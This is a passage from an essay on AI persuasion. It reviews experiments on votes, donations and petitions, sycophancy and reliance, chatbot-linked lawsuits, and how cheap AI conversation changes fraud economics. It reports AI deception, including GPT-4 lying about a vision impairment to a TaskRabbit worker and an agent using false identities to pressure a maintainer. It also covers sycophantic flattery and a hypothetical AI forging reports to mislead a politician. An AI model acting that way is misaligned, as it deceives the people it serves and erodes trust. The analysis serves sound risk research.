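### Opinions, votes and small gifts

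In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether AI can change people's preferences between candidates. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and by more among people who had opposed that candidate. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). Participants' views shifted even though they knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

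In a similar experiment about a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect was more than 10 points. Human campaigns also have larger effects on ballot measures than on candidates. Vargiu and Nai compare the results for candidates with those of political advertising, which on a realistic estimate changes less than one per cent of votes. But points of support are not equivalent to votes, because a person whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 24 out of 100 will probably still vote for Trump.

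The fourth experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used real money. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, which makes Claude more than three times as effective. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Claude's lead of 14.7 pence is more certain, with an interval of 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

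Facts may be less useful for getting people to act than for changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Telling the AI to provide information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures, adding 16.2 points. The best strategy, which combined the other seven, added 23.7. Across models and strategies, the effect on opinions did not predict the effect on signing, but the eight strategies differed little in their effect on signing, which makes a relationship hard to detect.

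Most of the extra signatures came from people who had already supported the cause. They approved of signing and had not yet done it, so they were hardly acting against their interests. But fraudsters also often rely on wishes their victims already have.

None of these outcomes comes close to serious self-harm. Someone who gives away an extra 21 pence of a bonus she has just received loses very little, and may be glad she did. She loses even less by changing her opinion about public policy. The shifts are also small compared with what a drastic act would require. Agreement ratings are not probabilities, but if they were, a move from 50 to 63 would take evidence only 1.7 times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. The woman who thought there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that a drastic act was best for her needed a ratio of about 990,000.

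### How long the effects last

After one month, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained in the *Levers* experiments, and about a third of the effect remained in Lin's American experiment. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot and the teacher's video each kept a little over half of their effect after five weeks.

In September 2026, five to ten months after the original conversations, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked 2,782 participants from the first three experiments to rate the same policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an interval of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the true figure could be zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and by then talking to the AI rather than a canvasser made no detectable difference to their donations.

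The small remaining effect suggests that at least some participants had changed their minds and were not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. How much this decay hinders a persuader who wants to cause harm depends on the act. A bank transfer takes minutes, and a victim who later doubts the reasons for it may not be able to reverse it. If the harm requires many steps over several months, the persuader has to keep talking to the victim.

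### Getting people to talk

The participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid. They heard from one persuader at a time, with no opponent to answer its claims. Campaigners and fraudsters have to win people's attention first, and their targets can leave, ask a friend or hear from the other side.

The use of text also favoured the AI. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute (54 words in 95 seconds), whereas people speak at roughly 150. Canvassers normally talk to people in person, but here they had to type. The human persuaders were strangers to the participants, so the results don't show that an AI would be more persuasive than a friend or a doctor.

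Chen and colleagues ran a small field test of how hard it is to get people's attention. They spent about $200 advertising a conversation with a chatbot on Meta's platforms, and 55 people wrote at least one message. In a second campaign, they offered $1 for taking part. Of the 8,253 people who saw that advertisement, 73 (fewer than 1 in 100) wrote at least two messages. If everyone who started a conversation had been persuaded as easily as the survey participants, the first campaign would have cost $74 per vote gained and the second $53.

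The chatbot looks cheaper than ordinary video advertisements, which Chen and colleagues put at $100 per vote, only because they assumed that an advertisement would have 1 per cent of its experimental effect in real life and that the chatbot would keep all of its effect. The 1 per cent figure was the lowest that any of the 12 experts they consulted gave. The median was 14 per cent, which would cut the cost of the advertisements to about $7 per vote, far less than the chatbot's.

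People may also object to AI campaigners. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), people in the United States and Britain imagined being contacted by a campaigner or a campaign chatbot. The study reports penalties both for using AI and for trying to persuade. However, Chen and colleagues found that their chatbot was equally persuasive whether it called itself a human or an AI. A persuader's main difficulty seems to be starting the conversation. Companies whose chatbots people already use do not have that problem. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025.

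## Influence built up over long use of a chatbot

Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. Many of them return for months and discuss their health, work and relationships. Most of the persuasion experiments described so far involved a single session. Where researchers checked months later, the effects had largely faded, but a chatbot that someone uses regularly can renew its influence the next day.

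### Why weeks of use differ from one conversation

Useful help builds trust. Suppose a new user thinks there is an even chance that a chatbot is right 95 per cent of the time rather than 60. She asks it ten questions whose answers she can check, such as how to repair a spreadsheet, and it gets all ten right. Ten right answers are (0.95 ÷ 0.6)¹⁰, or about 99, times as likely from the more reliable chatbot, so she should now be 99 per cent sure that she has that one. Her reasoning is sound for questions like these. But it gives her little reason to believe the chatbot when it agrees that her sister is exploiting her, because she can't check that answer and the chatbot has heard only her side.

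In a Google DeepMind trial reported in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a language model for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. With each session, participants felt closer to the model, rated it more competent, told it more about themselves and became more willing to take its advice. The changes were small, roughly 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations per session. Everyone in the trial talked to an AI, so some of the change may have come from getting used to the task.

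A regular user also gives the system a lot of personal information, but this seems to matter less than one might expect. Akbulut and colleagues gave some models summaries of the earlier conversations and others a summary of a long questionnaire. Users did not come to feel close to these models, or to see them as competent, any faster than with a model that knew nothing about them. At first, they were less willing to take advice from the personalised models. By contrast, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) found that access to personal information raised the share of people who said they followed a model's advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. Neither trial tested anything close to a year of a user confiding in a chatbot.

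Other people's opinions may also lose some influence. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Some discussed personal matters every other day with an AI designed to agree with them, stay neutral or challenge them, and others used no AI. By the end, people with the agreeable AI were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller than among people with the neutral AI. Users of the agreeable AI were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, but they spent no less time with other people, including friends who might have disagreed with the AI.

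### How training rewards agreement

Sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, can arise unintentionally. Developers commonly collect data on which responses people prefer, train a second model to predict those preferences, and reward the chatbot for responses that the second model scores highly. If people prefer agreement even when it is unwarranted, this process rewards unwarranted agreement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) adds that most such data records what people like at the time, which may differ from what serves them in the long run.

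In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company later said that adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that was limiting sycophancy.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged all of these posters to be wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases.

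They then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. After eight exchanges, those with the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, and about half a point lower on willingness to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging AI, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the agreeable one. Developers therefore have little commercial reason to remove sycophancy, as Cheng and colleagues point out.

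Sycophancy also bypasses one of the listener's best defences, which is to discount a speaker who stands to gain from being believed. When a chatbot calls a woman's sister exploitative, she has no such reason to doubt it. The chatbot has no stake in the quarrel, and its error follows from what she has already said. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, even ideal reasoners sometimes became sure of a falsehood when a chatbot favoured facts that suited their opinions.

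### Following advice and becoming attached

Luettgau and colleagues, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 British adults and had most of them discuss their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had done so said they had followed its advice. The rate stayed above 60 per cent even when the advice was hard to reverse, had large consequences or took a lot of time.

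This seems to contradict the sceptic's expectation that people become more careful when they have more to lose, but following good advice on important matters isn't careless, and the advice in this trial was mostly good. Only 0.09 per cent of the model's messages were potentially harmful, and a filter replaced them before participants saw them. The trial also relied on what people said they had done. In a comparison group who had only chatted about hobbies, 59.5 per cent also reported following the chatbot's advice. Participants who discussed personal problems had no better well-being afterwards than the hobby group.

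Longer trials have looked at attachment. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings to make some versions colder and others warmer and more eager for a relationship. In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth this lead had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, participants' sadness when conversations ended grew by about 2 points a week, and by more with the warmer versions.

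Kirk and colleagues compare this to dependence, in which people continue to want something they enjoy less and less. However, most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model. People can be sad about saying goodbye without being dependent. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to participants' mental or social health.

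*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. People who used it for longer each day finished the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers allowed for how they had started. But the researchers randomised only the topic and whether people typed or spoke. Participants chose how long to talk, so people whose month was going badly may have talked more for that reason. Average use was just over five minutes a day, so the trial also provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

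### Signs of harm in ordinary use

To see what happens outside trials, Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, examined 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, replace the user's moral judgement or take over personal decisions, and for signs that this had happened, such as the user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. One language model removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest. More than 95 per cent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

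In October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, OpenAI published estimates of the share who showed signs of crisis in a given week. It used automated methods to look for these signs in conversations. The table converts both sets of rates into numbers of people or conversations.

| What the company's researchers counted | Rate | Number at scale |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% per week | 560,000 of 800 million users |
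| ChatGPT users with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% per week | 1.2 million of 800 million users |
| ChatGPT users with signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to it | 0.15% per week | 1.2 million of 800 million users |
| Claude conversations with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% | 76,000 per 100 million conversations |
| Claude conversations with signs that the user's view of reality had become distorted | 0.048% | 48,000 per 100 million conversations |
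| Claude conversations with signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 18,000 per 100 million conversations |

The two companies' rates are not comparable, because one counts users and the other counts conversations, and one person can have many conversations. Both rates are also sensitive to small errors. If 1 user in 2,000 is really in crisis, and a detector finds all of them but also wrongly flags 1 in 2,000 of the others, the measured rate will be about twice the true rate, and about half of the people flagged will not be in crisis. But many people who come to harm never tell the chatbot, which is why Sharma and colleagues think their counts of actual harm are probably too low.

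OpenAI's figures show how many people in distress use ChatGPT, but not whether it caused the distress. In the US government's 2023 survey of drug use and health, about 5 per cent of adults said they had seriously thought about suicide in the past year. Any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many such people, and a chatbot that responds well may help some of them.

In the Claude study, when a conversation risked distorting a user's view of reality, the cause was usually sycophantic agreement and rarely outright invention. Typically, the user proposed a belief (for example, that colleagues were spying on them), the model confirmed it, and the user built on the confirmation. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe risks more favourably than average, which is a problem if developers train models on such ratings.

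Some users sent partners or relatives messages the model had drafted and soon regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These cases come close to meeting the informed standard for acting against one's interests, since the users rejected what they had done after thinking about it. Most of those who had adopted a false belief expressed no regret, so their statements don't show whether they would have regretted it if better informed.

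### The court cases

Several families have sued AI companies over deaths that followed long use of a chatbot. In October 2024 Megan Garcia filed a suit in federal court in Florida against Character Technologies, which runs the companion service Character.AI. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February. She alleged that he had become dependent on a chatbot that presented itself as a romantic partner, and that the company had designed its product to create this dependence. In May 2025 a judge allowed most of her claims to go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so the decision was not a finding that the chatbot caused his death. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed in principle to settle, which meant no jury would decide whether it had.

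Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that over several months ChatGPT became his closest confidant, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denied responsibility in its November reply. It said that Adam had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be partly true, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and encourage despair in another. By the end of 2025 the court had not ruled on what caused his death.

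Other lawsuits concern delusions. Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, sued OpenAI in November 2025. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman had read his whole conversation with ChatGPT and described his case in *The New York Times* that August. Over about 300 hours of conversation in three weeks, he came to believe he had discovered a world-changing mathematical theory. He asked more than 50 times whether it was real, and ChatGPT kept assuring him it was. He stopped believing it after he described the theory to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly false.

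Brooks did much of what a careful person should do by doubting the claim and asking for confirmation, but he kept asking the chatbot that had misled him. Its 51st answer in the same conversation was hardly independent of the first 50. A single answer from an outside source changed his mind.

### Amplifying a state or creating one

In these cases, the chatbot may have amplified a state the person was already in, or it may have created a new one. Amplification fits the Claude conversations, in which users usually supplied the belief themselves. Signs of harm in those conversations were also more common among people who were vulnerable, attached to the AI or inclined to treat it as an authority. Amplification also fits OpenAI's account of Adam Raine.

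Brooks's case and the experiments on sycophancy give some support to the view that chatbots create new states. Brooks had no history of mental illness. Cheng and colleagues found that the effects of sycophancy persisted after they allowed for age, personality and attitudes to AI, so the effects were not confined to an obviously vulnerable group. But becoming surer that you were right in a quarrel is very different from losing touch with reality, and one man's medical history can't show what he would have come to believe without ChatGPT.

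Studies of long-term users do not resolve this, because people choose whether to use a companion chatbot and whether to keep answering surveys. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and links sustained companionship with chatbots to lower well-being, through less contact with other people. Only 439 of those users answered again about a year later. The paper corrects for this loss statistically, but the correction can't show how the other 743 were doing.

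Random assignment solves the problem of self-selection if some participants use no chatbot, but few studies have such a group. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included one. Of the earlier three-to-five-week studies it discusses, only one had a control group, and people in that group used AI and the internet as usual.

Even a well-designed trial would probably be too small to detect the most serious harms. If a month of use caused a psychotic episode in 0.07 per cent of people, a trial of 981 participants would have about a 50 per cent chance of including no cases. Researchers also have to protect participants, so they keep conversations short, filter responses or exclude people in crisis. The absence of severe harm in these trials is therefore weak evidence that long, unsupervised use is safe for everyone.

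Current evidence that chatbots amplify beliefs people already hold is stronger than the evidence that they make healthy people ill. But amplification can still do serious harm. A man who suspects his colleagues of plotting against him may keep his job for years as long as nobody agrees with him. If a chatbot confirms his suspicion every evening until he resigns, it has influenced his decision, even though it did not give him the idea.

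This weakens the argument that no message of any length could lead a reasoning person into serious harm, though it does not refute Caplan's remark about ten words. The argument assumes that reasoning people discount bad evidence, but that is harder after long use, because they have come to trust the chatbot on other subjects and see no motive for it to mislead them. The argument also leaves out people who are already close to suicide, as Conrad Roy was. OpenAI estimates that more than a million people who may be in such a crisis talk to ChatGPT every week.

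Sycophancy is a poor way to control a particular person. It reinforces users' existing inclinations, so it would not by itself get a contented engineer to hand over a password.

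## From individual weakness to influence at scale

An AI system that needs one particular engineer's password has a much harder task than one that could use a password from any of 5,000 engineers. Suppose a fraudulent message has a 0.1 per cent chance of working on each person who receives it. Any one of them is very likely to resist. But if a persuader contacts 5,000 people, and one person's response tells us nothing about another's, the expected number of successes is 5,000 × 0.001 = 5. The chance of at least one success is:

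1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

So a message that fails 999 times in 1,000 is more than 99 per cent likely to work on somebody.

The same 0.1 per cent could arise in two very different populations. In one, everyone has a careless day about once in a thousand days, and the message works if it arrives then. A persuader who wrote to one engineer on 1,000 separate days would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. In the other, one person in a thousand always falls for the message and the rest never do, so writing to the same engineer 1,000 times is no better than writing once. In both, a persuader who writes once to each of 5,000 strangers can expect five successes, so counting the victims doesn't show which kind of population they came from.

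### Warnings and shared defences

In practice, people's responses are often linked. For example, the same spam filter may protect everyone on a persuader's list. Suppose the filter has a 50 per cent chance of blocking every copy of the message, and each copy has a 0.2 per cent chance of working if the filter lets them all through. The persuader can still expect five successes on average, but the chance of getting any at all falls from 99 per cent to about 50 per cent. If the filter fails, though, it fails for everyone, and the persuader can then expect ten successes instead of five.

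People also warn one another. Suppose a persuader contacts people one at a time and succeeds with 0.1 per cent of them. If 1 per cent report the message and the first report stops the campaign immediately, the chance of even one success before that report is at most 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.01), or about 9 per cent, however long the list is.

But a warning helps only those who hear it in time. A persuader who contacts all 5,000 people at once may have their replies before anyone reacts, and the victim of a romance fraud may suspect nothing for months. Warnings are also less useful if every message is different. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues found in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) that some criminal groups had begun using language models to write a new version of their opening "wrong number" text for each target.

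### Why fraudsters send implausible letters

Sending a message costs almost nothing, but somebody then has to correspond with everyone who replies. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, used this work to explain why so many fraudulent emails tell absurd stories about West African fortunes when their writers could easily have chosen somewhere less notorious. In one online collection of such emails, 51 per cent named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34 per cent named a different West African country.

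Herley calls a target viable if pursuing them would end in a payment. Let d be the share of people who are viable, G the net gain from each success and C the cost of each failure. Pursuing everybody is profitable only if:

d > C ÷ (G + C)

If 1 per cent of people are viable, for example, a success has to bring in more than 99 times what a failure costs. When viable people are rarer than that, the fraudster has to be selective, but he can't see who is credulous. A ridiculous letter solves this problem because sceptical people delete it. Those who still reply are unusually likely to pay eventually.

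Suppose a fraudster writes to a million people and each victim pays $2,000. A plausible letter attracts twice as many victims as an implausible one, but also far more people who back out before paying.

| | Plausible letter | Implausible letter |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| People who pay | 80 | 40 |
| Income | $160,000 | $80,000 |
| Result if each correspondence costs $20 | Loss of $240,000 | Profit of $60,000 |
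| Result if each correspondence costs 10 cents | Profit of $158,000 | Profit of $79,900 |

At $20 per correspondence, only the implausible letter makes money.

In Herley's model, the number of victims falls faster than the number of viable targets, because the fraudster has to be more selective when viable targets are rarer. In one of his examples, when the viable share of the population falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the share who become victims falls from 8.2 per cent to 0.34 per cent. Bad luck can also ruin a fraudster with little money. If one pursuit in 1,000 succeeds and each costs $20, he has a 37 per cent chance of spending $20,000 without finding a victim.

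Some people therefore avoid fraud only because finding them would cost attackers too much. In an extreme example, Herley imagines 10,000 tricks that each work on a different 1 in 10,000 people, so everyone is vulnerable to one of them. Yet even attackers who are fairly good at picking targets would make the most money by victimising fewer than 1 per cent of the population. A low rate of fraud is thus weak evidence that most people could resist a trick suited to them.

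Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley had no data on which letters succeed. Fraudsters who can't afford anything better may simply copy a cheap format that has worked before. That could well explain the Nigerian letters, but it doesn't affect Herley's arithmetic, which requires only that correspondence takes a lot of effort.

### When conversation becomes cheap

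A language model could make correspondence much cheaper. At 10 cents per correspondence, the plausible letter in the table finds twice as many victims as the implausible one and earns about twice as much. On these numbers, the fraudster should switch to the plausible letter once the cost falls below about $4.20. In Herley's formula, the share of viable people that the fraudster needs approaches zero as C does. He can then pursue people whom the implausible letter would have put off, and try several tricks on each of them.

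*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) argues that criminals who attack ordinary internet users for profit need either costs that grow more slowly than the number of people they attack or an efficient way to find viable targets. When conversation is cheap, they meet the first condition and have less need of the second. Attackers who don't need a profit never faced this constraint. For example, a government that wants one secret badly enough may be willing to pursue everyone who might know it.

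Fraud has not reached this point everywhere. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance fraud, most of them trafficking survivors whom criminals had forced to work in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. In one division of about 300 people, 87 per cent of the staff made first contact with targets and built their trust, mainly through scripted text chats. They looked for people who had money, seemed lonely and replied quickly, and dropped those who kept expressing doubts. A language model could keep talking to the doubters too, because the extra conversations would take up little staff time.

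From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 people they interviewed in this period said they had used ChatGPT in their daily work to translate messages, improve their style and draft replies. But nobody described a fraud that AI ran from beginning to end, and insiders said that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for automated access to the models. Senior staff took over when it was time to get the victim to pay. Even with a better chatbot, criminals would still have to pay people to move the stolen money.

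Gressel and colleagues ran a week-long trial to see whether an AI could do the trust-building. Participants exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day each, believing that both were human. One was a person with six hours of training in the fraudsters' methods. The other was an AI system, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that made typing errors, paused before replying and started conversations itself. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 per cent of participants, while the human partners persuaded 18 per cent. Participants also trusted the AI more and sent it most of their messages.

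Only 22 people completed the trial, so these percentages represent 10 and 4 people. The true rate for the AI could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds. Another 10 people enrolled but withdrew. The AI recommended a productivity app while the human partners recommended a puzzle app, and some people may have wanted one more than the other. Installing a free app is also very different from handing over one's savings, and the human partners had much less practice than real fraudsters. The trial is good evidence that an AI can pass as a friendly stranger for a week, but weak evidence that it would outperform a professional criminal.

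Click rates vary widely in experiments on phishing, in which a message tricks people into clicking a link or revealing a password. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reported an experiment on 101 people, in groups of about 25. An AI system researched each target in one group and wrote them a personal email, and 54 per cent clicked the link. Emails by human experts did equally well, while generic phishing emails got 12 per cent. The groups were too small to detect a moderate difference between the AI and the experts. In 2025 Reuters journalists worked with Heiding to send chatbot-written emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11 per cent clicked. A click is only the first step towards a loss. But even if AI emails are no better than an expert's, they allow a criminal to send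 everyone the kind of message that once took an expert's time.

### The case for a ceiling

AI can talk to many people cheaply, which multiplies the effect of its persuasive ability, so it matters how high that ability could go. At the lower levels, an AI would be at most as persuasive as a friend or a good salesman. Higher up, it would match the charismatic leaders who have convinced followers to devote their lives to a cause. Superpersuasion would go well beyond that. One form would give each of millions of people their own charismatic leader, with all the leaders working towards the same goal. Another would make individuals act wildly out of character by methods that nobody else understood. The highest level would be complete control, in which words or sounds could make listeners do anything their bodies can do.

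AI systems have already beaten champion debaters at changing opinions by text, but no experiment has shown anything close to the highest levels of persuasion, and there are reasons to doubt that any system could reach them. One is that intelligence can't fully make up for a lack of means. The best chess program will lose to a mediocre player if it starts with too few pieces. An AI that can only send text can't take somebody to dinner or give them a job, and the person can always stop reading. Caplan's remark about ten words is an extreme version of this point.

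Another reason is that people are hard to predict. To find words that would have a precise effect on someone, an AI would need a very accurate model of that person's mind, but it might know only what they have typed. Their response could also depend on small differences in mood or memory. Researchers can make an image-recognition program mistake one object for another by altering a picture very slightly, but they usually find the alteration by examining the program's internal numbers or testing a great many versions. Nobody can examine a person's mind in that way, and the person would remember the failed attempts.

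Even the most charismatic people have depended on circumstances for their influence. Rasputin had great influence over the last Russian tsar and his wife, partly because they believed he could heal their sick son. A thousand copies of Rasputin would not have had the same influence over a thousand other families.

These arguments count heavily against complete control, but much less against persuading millions of people by ordinary means, because a persuader at that scale doesn't have to predict what any one person will do.

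Mercier's doubts are about this kind of mass persuasion. In his 80,000 Hours interview, recorded around the beginning of 2024, he said he didn't think we should worry about AI making public debate worse. The internet already contains more articles than anyone could read, so another thousand on the same subject would find hardly any readers. Even if an AI wrote a more persuasive book than any human could, he expected that few people would read it and that most who did would already have strong views. He accepted that personal replies could help, and that the philosopher Peter Singer, for example, would probably persuade more of his readers if he could answer each one's objections. But Mercier doubted that enough people would take the time for such conversations.

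He also argued that honest journalists can use the same tools. Since people see far more reliable news than false news, an equal improvement in both should inform people more than it misleads them. When people can't check a claim themselves, they look at who published it, so a large amount of convincing false news need not damage their trust in a newspaper with a good record.

Mercier acknowledged that he knew little about language models, and his argument about attention is weaker now. It still applies to a stranger who wants to start a conversation, as Chen and colleagues' advertising test showed, but not to a chatbot people already use, which has their attention and often their trust. His point about honest competitors also applies better to public debate than to private fraud, where nobody argues the other side.

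### From eloquence to reliance

Many early worries about AI persuasion were about how well machines might argue. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) pointed out that an AI system doesn't tire, can draft many replies and send the most persuasive one, and can contact someone as often as works best. They also gave reasons it might be less persuasive than a person, including its lack of a body and first-hand experience, and people's distrust of new technology. They expected chatbots that had formed relationships with their users to spread messages much faster than people persuading one another, because the chatbots could reach millions directly. Ultimately, they feared that people's beliefs would come to depend on machines, or on the few people who run them.

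Later experiments confirmed the advantage of choosing among many replies, but found less benefit from personal information than Burtell and Woodside had expected. Some of the concern has since shifted from how eloquent AI is to how much people rely on it. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post from 2026, argues that people are wrong to picture a persuasive AI as a salesman. If an AI's advice is nearly always good, it is in people's interests to trust it, and they may never notice the rare times it misleads them.

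The post's main example is a politician whose AI has long served her well. She once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and her state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Later the AI tells her, falsely, that a longtime adviser is undermining her. A think-tank report and angry emails from voters seem to confirm this, but the AI wrote the report and some of the emails. She is like a listener who mistakes ten linked sources for ten independent ones. The post claims only that an AI could persuade most people to do something a little outside the normal range, not that it could make her believe something absurd, such as that 1 + 1 = 3.

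She could protect herself by checking what the AI tells her, but this takes time. Suppose she gets 1,000 recommendations a year and can investigate 50 of them. If she picks those at random, she has a 95 per cent chance of missing a single false recommendation. If she picks the 50 with the most at stake, she will probably investigate the claim about her adviser, but not a misleading figure in a routine briefing. Checking more would help, but it would slow her down, and rivals who trusted their AI could get ahead of her.

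People already exploit earned trust in this way. In March 2024 the software engineer Andres Freund found a hidden back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems use. Somebody calling themselves Jia Tan had added it after doing useful work on the project for more than two years. During that time other accounts, probably fake, had complained about slow progress until the overworked maintainer agreed to share control. He was accepting help from someone who had already been helpful, which is normally sensible, so no single message had to be especially persuasive.

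### Payment, allies and people with power

A persuader that can offer something useful may not need anyone's trust. In a test before the release of GPT-4 in 2023, researchers helped the model contact a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. The task was to solve a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. The lie helped, but he was there to earn money, and solving the puzzle was an ordinary job that did him no harm.

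This counts as inducement as well as deception, so it doesn't contradict the sceptic's claim about words, but it does limit what that claim implies about AI. Someone who would never agree to a harmful plan may do one small part of it for pay without knowing the purpose. An AI with no money can offer work instead, such as writing a report or fixing a program.

An AI could also look for people who already share its immediate aim. Suppose a town is divided over a new dam, and an AI's goal requires the dam. It doesn't have to convert the opponents if it can write the supporters' leaflets, plan their meetings and find them donors. The supporters already wanted the dam, so the AI hasn't persuaded them to act against their interests, even if the dam turns out to damage the town. If the opponents then use their own AI because they fear losing, both sides become more dependent on such systems. People's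 ability to resist persuasion doesn't prevent any of this, because the AI works with those who don't want to resist.

The number of people an AI influences also matters less than what they control. Suppose an AI has a 5 per cent chance of misleading each of nine officials about some decision. If each of them can act alone, the chance that it misleads at least one is 37 per cent. If only the head of the group can act, the chance that it misleads that person is 5 per cent. If at least five of the nine have to agree, and they judge independently, the chance that it misleads five or more is about 1 in 30,000. But if all nine get their advice from the same AI and tend to make the same mistakes, requiring five to agree offers much less protection, because the risk rises back towards 5 per cent.

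### Which plans a refusal can stop

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had used false identities to pressure a real software maintainer, who refused. The refusal may end a plan that depends on that maintainer, but if any of several thousand projects would do, the agent can try the next one. With a 0.1 per cent chance of success each time, it would probably succeed somewhere unless maintainers warned each other.

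Human resistance is therefore the greatest obstacle when a persuader needs a particular person to do something serious quickly. That person has a strong reason to check the request, and the persuader has no time to build a record of good advice and cannot switch to an easier target. Given a few months, the persuader could first make itself useful, as Jia Tan did. If a smaller favour were enough, the person would have less reason to be suspicious.

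People have hardly any reason to resist a request that requires no sacrifice from them. An engineer who would never hand over a password might install a software package because an AI that is usually right recommended it. If the package contains a back door, most of the damage may fall on customers who never spoke to the AI and had no chance to refuse.

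## What protects people from harmful persuasion

In most of the fraud and hoax cases, the victim trusted an untrustworthy source and acted before anyone else could step in. Protections can give people more information about the source, more time, or a second opinion, or they can make the harmful act harder to carry out. People's own checks work poorly against a speaker who hides what he wants.

### Knowing what the speaker wants

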